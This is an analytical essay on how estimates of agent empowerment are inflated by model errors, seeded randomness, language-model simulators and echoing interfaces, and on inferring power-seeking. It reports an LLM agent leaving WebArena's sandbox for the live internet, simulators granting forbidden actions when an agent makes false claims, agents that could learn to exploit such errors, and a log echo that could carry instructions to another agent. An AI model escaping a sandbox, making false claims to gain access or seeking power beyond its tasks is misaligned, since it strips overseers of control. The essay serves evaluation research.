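Jung and colleagues use a state with 100 actions to explain why they prefer capacity to the mutual information of an agent that uses all its actions equally often. Ninety-nine of the actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal use, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the agent rarely takes the exceptional action. Capacity is 1 bit, the value for a choice between two outcomes, because the maximisation gives that action half the weight.

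The same property makes capacity sensitive to errors. Suppose that none of the 100 actions has any effect, but the model wrongly predicts that the last one leads to a different state. The model is right about 99% of the actions, but the calculated empowerment is 1 bit instead of 0. If the model makes seven such mistakes, each with a different false outcome, the result is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Longer horizons give a model more action sequences to get wrong. Ten actions over five steps make 100,000 sequences. Suppose they all lead to the same outcome, but the model is wrong about one in a thousand and predicts a different false outcome for each. It then predicts 101 distinct outcomes, and the calculated empowerment is log₂ 101 = 6.7 bits instead of zero. If the agent used all the sequences equally often, the apparent mutual information would be only 0.02 bits. An accuracy of 99.9% is therefore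 a poor guide to the error in the maximum.

In a room where no action has any effect, only the actions the model gets wrong have distinct predicted outcomes, so the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gives them more probability. Errors that hide an action's real effect matter less if the agent has other ways to produce the same effect. For example, if 100 actions open four doors, with 25 actions for each door, and the model assigns one action to the wrong door, the estimated capacity is still 2 bits because 24 other actions open the correct door.

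One check is to take the few actions that received the most weight and try them in the real environment. Fifty trials of the exceptional action and 50 of an ordinary one would show that both lead to the same state, and the estimate would fall to about 0. If the actions have different effects, the mutual information in those trials is evidence of real influence, because no fixed choice of actions can give more than the true capacity. This check uses the model only to choose the actions, and the estimate must come from new trials, not the ones that trained the model.

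A model that averages over actions makes the opposite error. This can happen when the action accounts for little of what changes from one step to the next, so a network can predict almost as well without it. Suppose a model of the four live buttons gives predictions halfway between the truth and the average over all buttons. It gives the correct door a probability of 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%, so the capacity in the model is 0.45 bits instead of 2. If the model ignores the action completely, the capacity is 0.

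Averaging the predictions of several models can also reduce these errors. If ten models are trained on different parts of the data and only one wrongly predicts that the last of the 100 actions leads to a different state from the other 99, the averaged model gives this outcome a probability of 10%. The calculated empowerment then falls from 1 bit to 0.05. But if the effect is real and only one of the models has learned it, averaging lowers the estimate just as much.

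### Gaussian processes and deliberate optimism

When the physics was unknown, Jung and colleagues learned it with Gaussian processes, which fit curves and give both a prediction and a variance that is larger where there are few data nearby. They trained a separate process for each pair of action and state coordinate, so they used ten for a pendulum with five actions and two coordinates.

This helps in estimating empowerment because, where data are scarce, the predicted outcomes of all the actions are broad and overlap, so the calculated empowerment is low. A false difference between two actions therefore comes with a large variance, unlike in the lever example. But each process learns only from the transitions in which the agent took its action. Two actions with identical effects get separate models from separate data, and chance differences between those models can make it seem that the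 agent can choose between different outcomes.

Low scores in unfamiliar places would discourage an agent from exploring them, so Jung and colleagues raised those scores on purpose. If c is the calculated empowerment, N the number of action sequences, and u the uncertainty of the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent uses

adjusted score = c + u (log₂ N − c).

At the highest uncertainty, the adjusted score equals its upper limit, log₂ N. For the pendulum, which has 125 sequences, a calculated value of 2 bits and an uncertainty of 0.5 give an adjusted score of 4.5 bits.

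They tested this on the pendulum, which restarted from its hanging position every 500 steps. The agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes. R-MAX, a standard method that also encourages exploration, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely its grid divided the states. R-MAX also had to learn the external costs, and eventually performed somewhat better on them. The test is good evidence that inflated scores can help an agent explore a simple system, but it measures behaviour, not the accuracy of the estimates in bits. The adjusted score would be misleading as a measure of influence, because it gives the agent the most credit for actions whose effects have not been observed.

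### Empowerment without a full simulator

Predicting every detail of the next observation is difficult when much of it is random. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, proposed a method that predicts only a short list of numbers, called a latent state, that stands for the observation. The agent has a set of skills, each of which is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. The method scores a set of skills as follows:

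score = I(skill; predicted latent state) − average mismatch.

One network predicts the latent state from the actions, and another calculates a latent state from the observation that followed. The mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The information term rewards skills that use different actions, regardless of their effects. If two skills lead to the same observation but the first network gives them different latent states, the second network cannot match both, so the mismatch lowers the score. For the four dead buttons, the two terms should cancel once the agent has tried every button.

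Levy and colleagues compared their method with Skillset Empowerment, an earlier algorithm from their group that needs the true transition probabilities, and with versions of that algorithm that learned a model instead. Two test worlds had four rooms, and after every action the program moved the agent to the matching point in a random room. Two others showed a coloured QR code in which every pixel changed after each action. In each pair, the more complex world also had an object that the agent could move. The fifth world, a car in a valley, was deterministic. The table shows the average amount of information between skills and final states over five training runs, converted from nats to bits.

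| World | Levy and colleagues' method | True simulator | Learned latent model (BYOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 9.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Four rooms with object | 12.4 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| QR code | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| QR code with object | 9.4 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Car in a valley | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

The BYOL version's training does not encourage its latent model to give different observations different latent states. If the model merges observations that the agent can tell apart, the measured influence is too low, as it is for a model that averages over actions. Another version, which learned to generate full observations, matched the true simulator in the deterministic car world but, like BYOL, failed to learn useful skills in the random ones. Levy and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate predictions, since the network could neither represent an agent that might land in any of four separate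 rooms nor predict every pixel of a new QR code.

These results support the claim that the method finds as many distinct skills as an algorithm with a perfect simulator. The method also did not fail on the QR code, which resembles the random screen where the learned simulators failed. But the agent had substantial influence in every test world, so the results don't show how the method scores an agent with none. The researchers measured the size of the final set of skills, not the accuracy of the score that the algorithm maximises during training. That score is a lower bound on a quantity that can exceed the true information between skills and states, so the score could still be inflated.

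Levy and colleagues describe two ways the training score can be too high. First, when the set of skills is large, the method may count redundant skills as distinct, even though this causes some mismatch. They therefore train a new, more flexible predictor before deciding how many skills to allow. Second, skills that use untried actions can raise the information term before there are any observations that could produce a mismatch. For example, an agent that has pressed only one of its four dead buttons could get credit for the other three until it presses them. Like the adjusted scores of Jung and colleagues, this error encourages exploration and is corrected only if the agent tries the actions.

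Levy and colleagues also warn that the method measures longer-term empowerment poorly in very random worlds because its skills are fixed sequences of actions.

### Dice that depend on earlier actions

Even a simulator with correct rules can inflate empowerment estimates if its random numbers are not truly random. Most programs use a pseudorandom generator, which produces a sequence of numbers that look random but follow entirely from a starting number called the seed. Researchers often fix the seed so they can repeat an experiment exactly. The simulator takes the next number in the sequence whenever a chance event occurs.

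An agent in a hypothetical text game can "look" or "wait" on each of five turns before the game rolls a die. Looking uses one number from the game's seeded random sequence, because the game chooses a detail to describe, while waiting uses none. The agent can look zero to five times, so it can choose which of six positions in the sequence determines the roll. If those positions give six different results, the agent has log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits of control over the die. With a six-sided die, some of the results usually coincide, and the average over all seeds is about 2.0 bits. The game's designers intended looking to have no effect on the die, so the agent's true empowerment over it is 0.

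With a fixed seed, each number of looks always produces the same result, so the calculation gives 2.6 bits even if the agent doesn't know the sequence. If the experimenter draws a new seed for every trial, all six faces are equally likely after any number of looks, so the capacity is 0.

A fixed seed can also remove noise that should lower empowerment. The lamp switch that fails one time in ten then either always works or always fails at a given point in the sequence. In both cases its capacity is 1 bit instead of 0.53.

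The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari games for testing learning algorithms. The games originally responded the same way whenever a player repeated the same moves, so an algorithm could score well by memorising moves without reacting to the screen. The developers later added "sticky actions", which give the environment a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

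Sticky actions make it harder to steer towards a particular random number, but they also reduce real control. If the four live buttons worked this way, one press would give the agent at most 1.27 bits instead of 2. An experimenter can avoid this loss by instead using a new seed in every trial and keeping a separate sequence for each kind of chance event. For example, the die could always use the number reserved for the sixth turn, whatever the agent did before. Separate sequences alone would stop the agent from choosing its roll but wouldn't restore the switch's failures, so the new seeds are necessary too. The experimenter then needs enough trials of each action sequence to keep the sampling error small.

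### Language models that play the environment

In some environments for language-model agents, another language model simulates the website, tool or game in place of a program. It takes a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, and generates what happens next. This takes less work than building working software, but the next state depends on what is plausible according to the model.

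Suppose an agent without a key writes, "I unlock the safe with the key in my pocket." A program that tracks the agent's possessions would reject the action, but a language model continuing the story may write that the safe opens. If the agent can make 16 different claims like this and the simulator turns each into a different fact, the agent appears to have 4 bits of empowerment. A real environment would reject all 16 in the same way, so the true value is 0.

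A language model used as a simulator can also invent states that depend on the agent's wording. If the description never mentions what is in a drawer, the model has to make up the contents when the agent opens it. Suppose the agent has eight ways to phrase the command, such as "open the drawer" and "pull the drawer out", and each always produces its own distinct contents. The agent then has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of control over the contents, although a real drawer would contain the same things however the agent described opening it. The figure falls to 0.78 bits if each phrasing produces its own contents half the time and otherwise one of the eight at random, and to 0 if the contents follow the same probability distribution for every phrasing.

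These errors change what the simulated world contains, so they would remain even if the experimenter compared the environment's states and not just the text of the replies.

### How accurate language models are as simulators

Tests from 2025 show that how accurately language models predict an action's result depends heavily on the task. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) tested all 100 possible transitions in a grid of 25 cells with four moves. Accuracy fell noticeably when the prompt left out the detailed rules and the models had to infer them from general knowledge. *RLVR-World* (2025) used a set of text games and found that all the models performed much better when the action left the state unchanged. Compared with ordinary training on examples, training with rewards for correct predictions improved accuracy by 34.7% on the unchanged cases but by only 8.9% on the changed ones.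 *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes from earlier tests on the same games that language models are unreliable simulators with prompting alone.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, made the task easier in one respect by giving the simulator the complete current state and the code of the tool the agent was calling. The simulator had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The researchers compared these predictions with what the code did. They tested seven language models, without their step-by-step reasoning modes, on 400 tool calls from 167 environments. The table shows how often the resulting state was exactly right.

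| Changes that the call should make | Number of calls | Correct state, range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The models got the state right in 32.5% to 42.3% of all 400 calls. A state counted as wrong if any field was wrong, and some fields, such as a timestamp from the computer's clock, were impossible to predict. These low scores therefore exaggerate how often a simulator would mislead an agent about something important.

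The models sometimes gave a correct reply when the simulated state was wrong. Liu and colleagues found that, for four of the models, the reply matched the real one exactly in 50% to 64% of the calls that had at least three changes and a wrong state. Empowerment estimates based on the replies can therefore differ from estimates based on the underlying state. Suppose four commands each store a different record, and the simulator confirms all four but stores nothing. The estimate would be 2 bits from the replies and 0 from the state. The real tool would give 2 bits, so here the estimate from the replies would happen to be right.

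Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, tested the more usual situation in which the simulator has to work out the current state from the history. They wrote or adapted 1,632 interactions involving code, business tools, games, mathematics and science software, and customer-service dialogues, and obtained each correct answer by running the final action in a real program. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13%. Every model failed on 631 of the items. Two models built specifically to simulate environments scored 14.46% and 5.21%. The lower-scoring one is a product of Patronus AI, where Saban and colleagues work, so there is no sign that the test favoured it.

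Success depended strongly on how far the effects of the action reached:

| Effect of the final action | Average success over 20 models |
|---|---|
| No change to the state | 43.49% |
| Changes one thing that the action names | 27.12% |
| Changes two or more things that the action names | 27.54% |
| Also changes things that the action doesn't name | 5.10% |

The 43.49% for actions that change nothing is much lower than the 99–100% in EnvSimBench because GlobeBench also required the simulator to produce the correct output, often from information many turns earlier. In EnvSimBench, the simulator could get the state right by predicting no changes. Success in GlobeBench fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the decisive information was more than 40 turns back, but distance was probably not the cause. The drop disappeared when the researchers compared items built from the same template, and nearly all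 of the hardest items were long audits in which a single wrong value counted as failure.

### Whether the errors add influence or hide it

Low accuracy in a simulator doesn't show that its empowerment estimates are too high. Suppose a room has four buttons that each open a different door, and in the simulator each button always opens the same wrong door, with no two buttons opening the same one. The simulator's accuracy would be 0%, but its capacity would be exactly 2 bits, the same as the real room's. The estimate depends on whether actions with different effects in the real room also have different effects in the simulator, and whether actions with the same effect still share one.

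Many of the errors in both benchmarks would lead to underestimates of an agent's influence. When a call should have changed at least five fields, many of the models Liu and colleagues tested predicted no change. The low success on indirect effects in GlobeBench is also consistent with simulators that update what an action names but miss its further consequences. An agent that exerts influence through such indirect effects would look less powerful than it is.

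Other errors add influence that the agent doesn't have. In one of the games that Saban and colleagues examined, the agent tried to craft an item after earlier turns had used up its quota. The game refused, but Qwen 3.8 Max failed to apply a limit from eleven turns earlier and predicted that the agent had made the item. If a simulator consistently made this mistake, choosing whether to try would give the agent 1 bit of control over its stock that the game doesn't allow. Saban and colleagues also describe an error with the opposite effect. In a voting system, Grok 4.6 applied all the rules correctly but had the wrong value for a hidden quantity, 262 instead of 89, so it predicted that the system would deny a request that the real system allowed.

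Few studies have measured how often simulators let agents do forbidden things. EnvSimBench includes 20 tool calls that the real code rejected, and all seven models correctly predicted that none of them would change the state. With only 20 calls, however, a model's true error rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. The conditions were also favourable, because the simulators could read the code that rejected the calls, and the calls came from recorded sessions of an ordinary agent, not one trying to talk its way past a rule.

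In GlobeBench, the simulators were correct on 53.16% of the items in which the real program returned an error or blocked the action, compared with 16.16% when the action succeeded. Most of that gap exists because the error and blocked items were easier, and it shrank to 4.57 percentage points within templates that produced both kinds of item. Some of the 46.84% of error and blocked items that the simulators got wrong were refusals with the wrong type of error, or cases in which the language model declined to answer the benchmark question, so the share of forbidden actions that the simulators granted could be far lower. The simulators predicted an error on only 1.21% of the actions that succeeded.

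Maximisation makes these rates hard to interpret. If an agent can phrase a request in a thousand ways and a simulator wrongly grants 1% of them, each with a different result, the agent appears able to choose among 11 outcomes, including refusal. That is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of influence over something it can't affect. A benchmark that averages over ordinary actions would show 99% correct refusals. Estimating empowerment in such a simulator requires knowing its worst errors, which the published averages don't show.

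An overly generous simulator would inflate effective empowerment less if the agent never made false claims, but the agent could learn to make them if it were trained in the same simulator. Saban and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning would train the agent to exploit the simulator's mistakes, though they didn't test this. An agent rewarded for claiming to have keys would do so more often, and its estimated influence would rise even though it had gained no ability that worked outside the simulator.

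Errors may also accumulate over a long session. Once a simulator has wrongly written that the agent has a key, the key is part of the history, and the simulator may let the agent open every later door with it. Neither benchmark measures this, since both test one prediction at a time from a correct starting point. *From Word to World* (2025) called it an open question whether language models can simulate many steps in a way that would also work in the real environment.

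Better training has helped only a little so far. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on about 6,000 examples of tool calls, and it predicted the correct state in 45.3% of cases, against 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. That difference is 12 calls out of 400 and could be due to chance. Empowerment can be measured more reliably if ordinary code keeps the state and decides what each action changes, and the language model only describes the result. The safe then stays locked whatever the agent claims, and the drawer has the same contents for all eight phrasings. When there is no code to run, the experimenter can still take the actions that account for most of the estimated influence and repeat them on the real website or tool, if that is safe.

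## Control over text that changes nothing important

An empowerment estimate can mislead even when the data, the estimator and the model of the world are perfect, because empowerment counts every difference between outcomes that the agent can bring about, whether or not anyone would care about it. If most of those differences are in the wording of a reply, the estimate in bits is correct but is a poor measure of the agent's power.

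### Interfaces that repeat the command

A text game has four commands that do nothing except make the game repeat them, with replies such as "You typed PULL. Nothing happens." Each command produces a different reply, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as if the commands had four different real effects. With a hundred such commands, empowerment is 6.6 bits. If the player can type any string of 20 lower-case letters and the game repeats it, empowerment is 20 × log₂ 26 = 94 bits. These values are not caused by sampling error, so more data and a better network would not lower them.

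The game has the kind of sensor that Salge and colleagues described, which records every action the agent has taken. An analyst can easily overlook such a sensor in ordinary software. For example, a search page shows the query above the results, a browser's address bar often contains it too, and a command line prints the name of a program it cannot find.

An echo adds more to effective empowerment the longer it stays visible. Suppose an agent chooses uniformly among the dead commands, independently of what it typed before. With γ = 0.9, the observation right after an action gets only 9% of the weight. If each reply replaces the last one, most later observations repeat a different command, so the first action has little effect on what the agent sees. If the game keeps a transcript on the screen, every later observation still contains the first command.

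| Dead commands | One-step empowerment | Effective empowerment, echo visible for one step | Effective empowerment, transcript stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.02 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.21 bits | 6.0 bits |

Even a short-lived echo of a hundred commands adds about as much to an empowerment estimate as the 0.19 bits that Song and colleagues measured for agents that reasoned step by step in Gridworld.

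The prompts that their agents received in WebArena contained an echo of this kind, a field that repeated the agent's previous action. If the later observations that EELMA reads include that field, the action appears word for word in the observation one step later. The researchers do not specify what the networks read. They list the page and the previous action as separate parts of each recorded session, so they could have left the field out.

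If the field was there, it could add up to about 0.09 bits to the estimate for each bit of entropy in the agent's actions. That is up to 0.36 bits for an agent whose next action has an entropy of 4 bits, and the average estimates for the OpenAI models in WebArena ran from 0.36 to 0.71 bits. The average estimate was slightly negative when an agent typed invalid login details, which the field would also have repeated, so its contribution may be smaller. But this evidence is weak, because an agent that types the same wrong password again and again is predictable, and repeating its actions would add little to the estimate.

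### Invented tool calls in τ-bench

Song and colleagues ran three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on the airline and retail parts of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In the airline part, the empowerment estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 bits to 0.71 and 0.74. In the retail part, the estimates were higher for the smaller models than for the larger ones, and all three models passed only 3% to 7% of the 115 tasks. The researchers attribute the reversal to the smaller models inventing invalid tool calls. Each invalid call produced its own error message, and EELMA counted the choice of error message as control.

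Incompetence can raise the score. For example, one agent doesn't know the customer's order number, so it makes up one of eight numbers, all equally likely. The software rejects each with a message that includes the number, so the call carries 3 bits of information about the reply. A second agent asks the customer first, then makes the right call 90% of the time and each of two wrong ones 5% of the time, which gives at most 0.57 bits. The second agent scores lower even though it usually completes the request and the first never affects an order.

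This explanation is plausible, but the retail results include too few passes to show how much of the effect it accounts for. Each model passed roughly three to eight tasks, and even a difference between four and eight passes could easily be chance. The models' retail ranking is therefore uncertain, and one can be confident only that the smaller models' extra bits did not bring extra success. The airline ranking is also uncertain, because the gap of 0.03 bits between the two larger models is smaller than the variation of up to 0.06 bits between training runs on WebArena data.

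Some of the extra bits may also be inflation in the strict sense. Invented identifiers rarely repeat, so the error messages would rarely repeat either, and a network that had memorised which message followed which call would overestimate the connection between them. τ-bench has no exact value to compare with the estimate, so memorised patterns can't be separated from real influence over the error text.

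Song and colleagues advise caution in reading the estimates when agents perform near the floor. That advice is sound, but following it requires task scores. One attraction of empowerment is that it can be estimated without tasks, and an analyst without task scores cannot tell from the estimate alone whether an agent is at the floor.

### Leaving the Reddit sandbox

WebArena runs copies of websites, including one of Reddit, in a sandbox meant to keep the agent off the live internet. The agent is allowed to go directly to any web address, though, and Qwen2.5-32B used an address outside the sandbox in 43 of 106 Reddit sessions (40.6%), more than double the rate of any other model Song and colleagues tested. Using these addresses raised Qwen2.5-32B's estimated empowerment.

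The researchers recorded where the model went:

| Destination | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The real Reddit site | 130 | 56.8% |
| A blank browser page | 49 | 21.4% |
| Reddit's help site | 41 | 17.9% |
| Other sites | 9 | 3.9% |

Song and colleagues describe the effect both as artificial inflation of the estimate and as genuine control that is irrelevant to the task. The second description is better, because an agent that opens the real Reddit determines what it will see next, and the estimate should include that control. The first description fits only if the estimate is supposed to indicate how good the agent is at WebArena's tasks.

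The blank pages are a less clear case. Opening one is a distinct result that the agent can choose, so it adds to the information between actions and later states. But a blank page gives the agent nothing to read or click, so an analyst would be wrong to treat the increase from those 49 visits as greater reach.

Calling this control "irrelevant to the task" also reflects the benchmark's point of view. For someone responsible for the system's security, an agent on the live internet matters more than any number of completed forum tasks, and the same bits that distort a comparison of skill would be the most useful part of the result. Song and colleagues think the model confused the copy with the original, but the estimate would have risen in the same way if the model had left the copy on purpose.

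### Comparison with measures of variety

Song and colleagues defend empowerment by arguing that it tracks performance better than simpler measures that also need no tasks. They compared it with the entropy of the states an agent visited, the entropy of its actions, how much of the environment it covered, the length of its sessions, and the share of its states that were not repeats. In WebArena, across 16 combinations of four models and four websites, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.39 with reward, and none of the other five measures exceeded 0.16. In τ-bench, empowerment again had the highest correlation, 0.71, based on six points.

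These results weakly favour empowerment. With 16 points, the uncertainty around a correlation of 0.39 runs from about −0.13 to 0.74, so the data are compatible with no relationship and with the best alternative's correlation of 0.16. With six points, a random ordering would produce a correlation of 0.71 or more about 7% of the time.

Pooling the two τ-bench domains can also hide a failure in one of them. Suppose empowerment and reward rank the three airline agents in the same order and the three retail agents in opposite orders, and every airline agent scores above every retail agent on both measures. The pooled correlation is still 0.77. Song and colleagues call the τ-bench correlations descriptive because they combine a domain where the method worked with one where it did not.

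The performance measure matters too. The researchers use discounted reward, which gives less credit to a success that takes more steps. OpenAI's o3 solved the most Reddit tasks of the three OpenAI models, but a typical success took it about 20 steps, compared with 14 for GPT-4o.

| Model on the Reddit copy | Tasks solved | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
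| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

In the published figures for the three OpenAI models on all four websites, empowerment has a rank correlation of 0.43 with discounted reward, but only 0.10 with the share of tasks solved. Discounted reward is a reasonable choice, since effective empowerment also gives more weight to the near future. But the results support a narrower claim than "empowerment measures capability", because empowerment in WebArena was higher for agents that succeeded quickly but was hardly related to how often they succeeded.

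The relationship also varied between websites. Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on the copies of GitLab (a site for software projects) and Reddit, and on the administration pages of an online shop, but no clear relationship on the shop's customer pages. They suggest that the customer tasks depend on reasoning about prices, which an agent can get wrong however well it navigates the site.

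None of these comparisons tests whether empowerment ignores trivial text. A screen of random numbers raises the entropy of the states an agent visits but not its empowerment, whereas adding a hundred commands that the game echoes but otherwise ignores raises both.

### A switchboard that beats a working door

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved that this problem remains even when one knows every probability exactly. They worry that a robot that assists a human by maximising the human's empowerment may give the human many choices but no way to get anything they want.

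In one example, the human wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps. A board also has seven switches that affect only their own positions. The robot can choose an arrangement where the switches work and the rooms stay locked, or one where the rooms open and the switches are frozen.

With the switches working, the human can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories and an empowerment of log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the rooms working, the human can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps and then remain there, or stay outside throughout. This gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories and an empowerment of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

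| Arrangement | Empowerment | Chance of entering the chosen room |
|---|---|---|
| Switches work, rooms locked | 9 bits | 0 |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the switches. In general, with N rooms, m switches and T steps, the switches give T log₂(m + 1) bits and the rooms give log₂(NT + 1). The switches give more whenever there are more switches than rooms, so five are enough for four rooms, and the margin grows without limit with more switches or steps.

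The researchers count whole histories, so the order and timing of each action add to the human's empowerment. The preference for the board remains even if only the final arrangement counts. The human can leave the board in 64 different positions after three steps, which is 6 bits. With the rooms open, the human can end in one of four rooms or outside, which is 2.3 bits.

The researchers say that the language model Claude derived the mathematics and drafted the paper under one author's direction. Anyone can check the example by counting, without trusting the proofs.

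### Goal revelation and goal attainment

One possible repair is to count only influence that has to do with the agent's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal G and the history ξ (the sequence of states that follows), starting from state s:

Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s).

Goal revelation measures how much an observer who watches the history learns about the goal behind it. In the example, it is 0 bits when the rooms are locked, because the human tries the door and the same thing happens whatever the goal. When the rooms are open, it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Goal revelation cannot exceed empowerment or the entropy of the goal, so a huge switchboard cannot raise it above 2 bits.

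But goal revelation does not depend on whether the goal is achieved. The researchers show this with an interface for two goals that delivers the right outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way unrelated to the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each request produces the other outcome, the human never succeeds, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because the history identifies the goal just as well.

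An echo has the same effect as crossed wires. Suppose an agent in the button room wants one of the four doors open, each equally likely to be its goal, and always presses the matching button.

| Room | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of opening the chosen door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Live buttons, each wired to the wrong door | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Dead buttons, screen names the button pressed | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
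| Dead buttons, no echo | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Only the last column separates the room that works from the rooms that don't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore favour a measure of goal attainment, which Heitzig had developed earlier with Ram Potham under the name individual power. For each goal g on a list, one works out C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if they were pursuing it, with an optional discount for delay. Individual power is then

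log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the exponent ζ is at least 1. Four goals that are all certain of success give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one certain goal with three impossible ones gives 0. With ζ = 1, four goals that each succeed half the time give 1 bit. With ζ = 2 they give 0, so a larger exponent favours reliable success over a wide choice of uncertain prospects. In the locked rooms the sum is 0 and individual power is minus infinity.

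The main theorem shows that empowerment is at least as large as goal revelation. If the goals are mutually exclusive and equally likely, individual power also gives a lower bound on goal revelation. In the swapped-wire example, this bound is 0.53 bits before the swap and 0 after it. An agent with high attainment therefore has some empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee any attainment.

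The researchers also tested how far the measures disagree in 1,000 random environments with no irrelevant details or crossed wires. Each environment had 50 states, with eight actions and five outcomes per state, and the researchers treated every outcome as a possible goal. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits and average goal revelation was 0.497 bits, so most of the influence related to goals. But the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of environments. The test covered only single-step choices, and agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

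Attainment can both understate and overstate a person's control. The zeros for the miswired rooms assume that the person keeps pressing the button that used to be right. Someone who noticed the change could still open any door by pressing a different button, and the 2 bits of empowerment correctly describe that ability. Attainment also counts goals that would come true without the person's help. If a lamp and a heater both switch themselves on every evening, someone with the two goals "lamp on" and "heater on" has an individual power of 1 bit but no influence over either.

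Ruiz-Serra and colleagues address the second weakness with another minimum, which compares success with chance and allows goals to overlap. Let P be the probability that a session achieves its own goal, N the number of goals, and K the average number of goals on the list that a session achieves, intended or not. A goal picked at random would then come true with probability q = K/N, and

goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

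For the lamp and the heater, P and q are both 1, so the minimum is 0. The formula also gives a positive value when P is lower than q, as it would be for someone who never gets what they wish for, so one has to check which is larger.

One could apply this to the retail part of τ-bench, using its 115 tasks as the goals. If a session never completes a task other than its own, an agent that passes 3% of the tasks has at least 0.16 bits of empowerment per session, and one that passes 7% has at least 0.38. Making more kinds of invalid call would not change either figure. But the measure is a pass rate in different units, and it needs a list of gradable tasks, which researchers hoped to avoid by measuring empowerment.

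### Deciding which outcomes count

A less drastic remedy is to keep empowerment and sort the outcomes into categories before calculating it. If f is the rule that assigns each outcome O to a category, then for any fixed way of choosing the actions A,

I(A; O) = I(A; f(O)) + I(A; O | f(O)).

The first term is the agent's influence over the categories, and the second is its influence over everything the categories leave out. Suppose two of four buttons open a door, the other two leave it shut, and a screen names the button pressed. If the agent uses all four equally often, the total is 2 bits. With the categories "door open" and "door shut", the first term is 1 bit, from the door, and the second is 1 bit, from the text on the screen. Reporting both terms shows readers how much of an estimate comes from influence over wording.

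The simplest rule deletes the agent's own command from the reply. This removes exact echoes, but not paraphrases of the command or error codes that differ between invalid commands. A more thorough rule ignores the text and records the state of the underlying software. In the retail part of τ-bench, that state would be the shop's records. Invalid calls leave those records unchanged, so they would all fall into one category, and the estimated empowerment of the agent that invented eight order numbers would drop from 3 bits to 0.

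Counting only changes to records can miss influence that matters. If a customer-service agent tells a customer that no refund is possible, the customer may give up. The shop's records stay the same, but the agent has influenced the result that matters most to the customer. Song and colleagues say more generally that empowerment does not capture power over other people's beliefs and decisions.

An echo can matter if somebody reads it. A line in an error log is harmless when nobody reads the log, but if a second agent takes instructions from it, the first agent's ability to write any 20 letters there is a channel of up to 94 bits per message. An analyst who puts all error messages in one category would remove that channel from the estimate.

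Someone has to decide which differences count, and the choice depends on the purpose of the measurement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. That is true of most people, but someone who runs a laboratory with a sterile room may disagree. The researchers stress that all their results are relative to the chosen list of goals, and that a robot that maximises attainment could benefit by manipulating the list. They do not claim that any of the measures is safe as an objective on its own.

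The choice of which outcomes count as important can bias an empowerment estimate even when nobody is trying to maximise it. A company that reports on its own agent has a reason to classify awkward outcomes as unimportant, and a critic has a reason to classify them as important. Fixing the categories before the agent runs, and letting someone other than the developer choose them, would limit both biases.

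Sorting outcomes into categories also does not account for how much each outcome matters. A choice between two background colours counts as 1 bit, and so does a choice between keeping and deleting a customer database. Song and colleagues give the example of a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Individual power does not solve this problem because it treats all the goals on the list alike. An analyst who wants the database to count for more has to use a list or a set of categories that leaves out the colours.

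## From an inflated estimate to a false finding of power-seeking

Power-seeking is a behavior, but an empowerment estimate describes only what an agent can affect. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) counts an AI system as power-seeking if it gathers resources, avoids supervision or resists shutdown more than its tasks require. An agent can have a lot of control because its job requires it, and an agent with almost no control can keep trying to get more. Inferring power-seeking from an estimate in bits therefore requires several other pieces of evidence.

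### From a number to a motive

| What the analyst has to show | Example | What can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a lot of influence | The estimate for a session is 2 bits | A short log, a network that has memorised it, a generous simulator, an interface that echoes commands |
| An action increased that influence | The estimate rises after the agent logs in | More or less data after the action than before it, a permission that someone else granted |
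| The agent's own choice explains the increase | The agent logged in although its task didn't call for it | Instructions, a task that nobody could do otherwise, a misunderstanding |
| The agent makes such choices across tasks | It does the same in other jobs and under other prompts | Too few tasks, false alarms that outnumber real cases |

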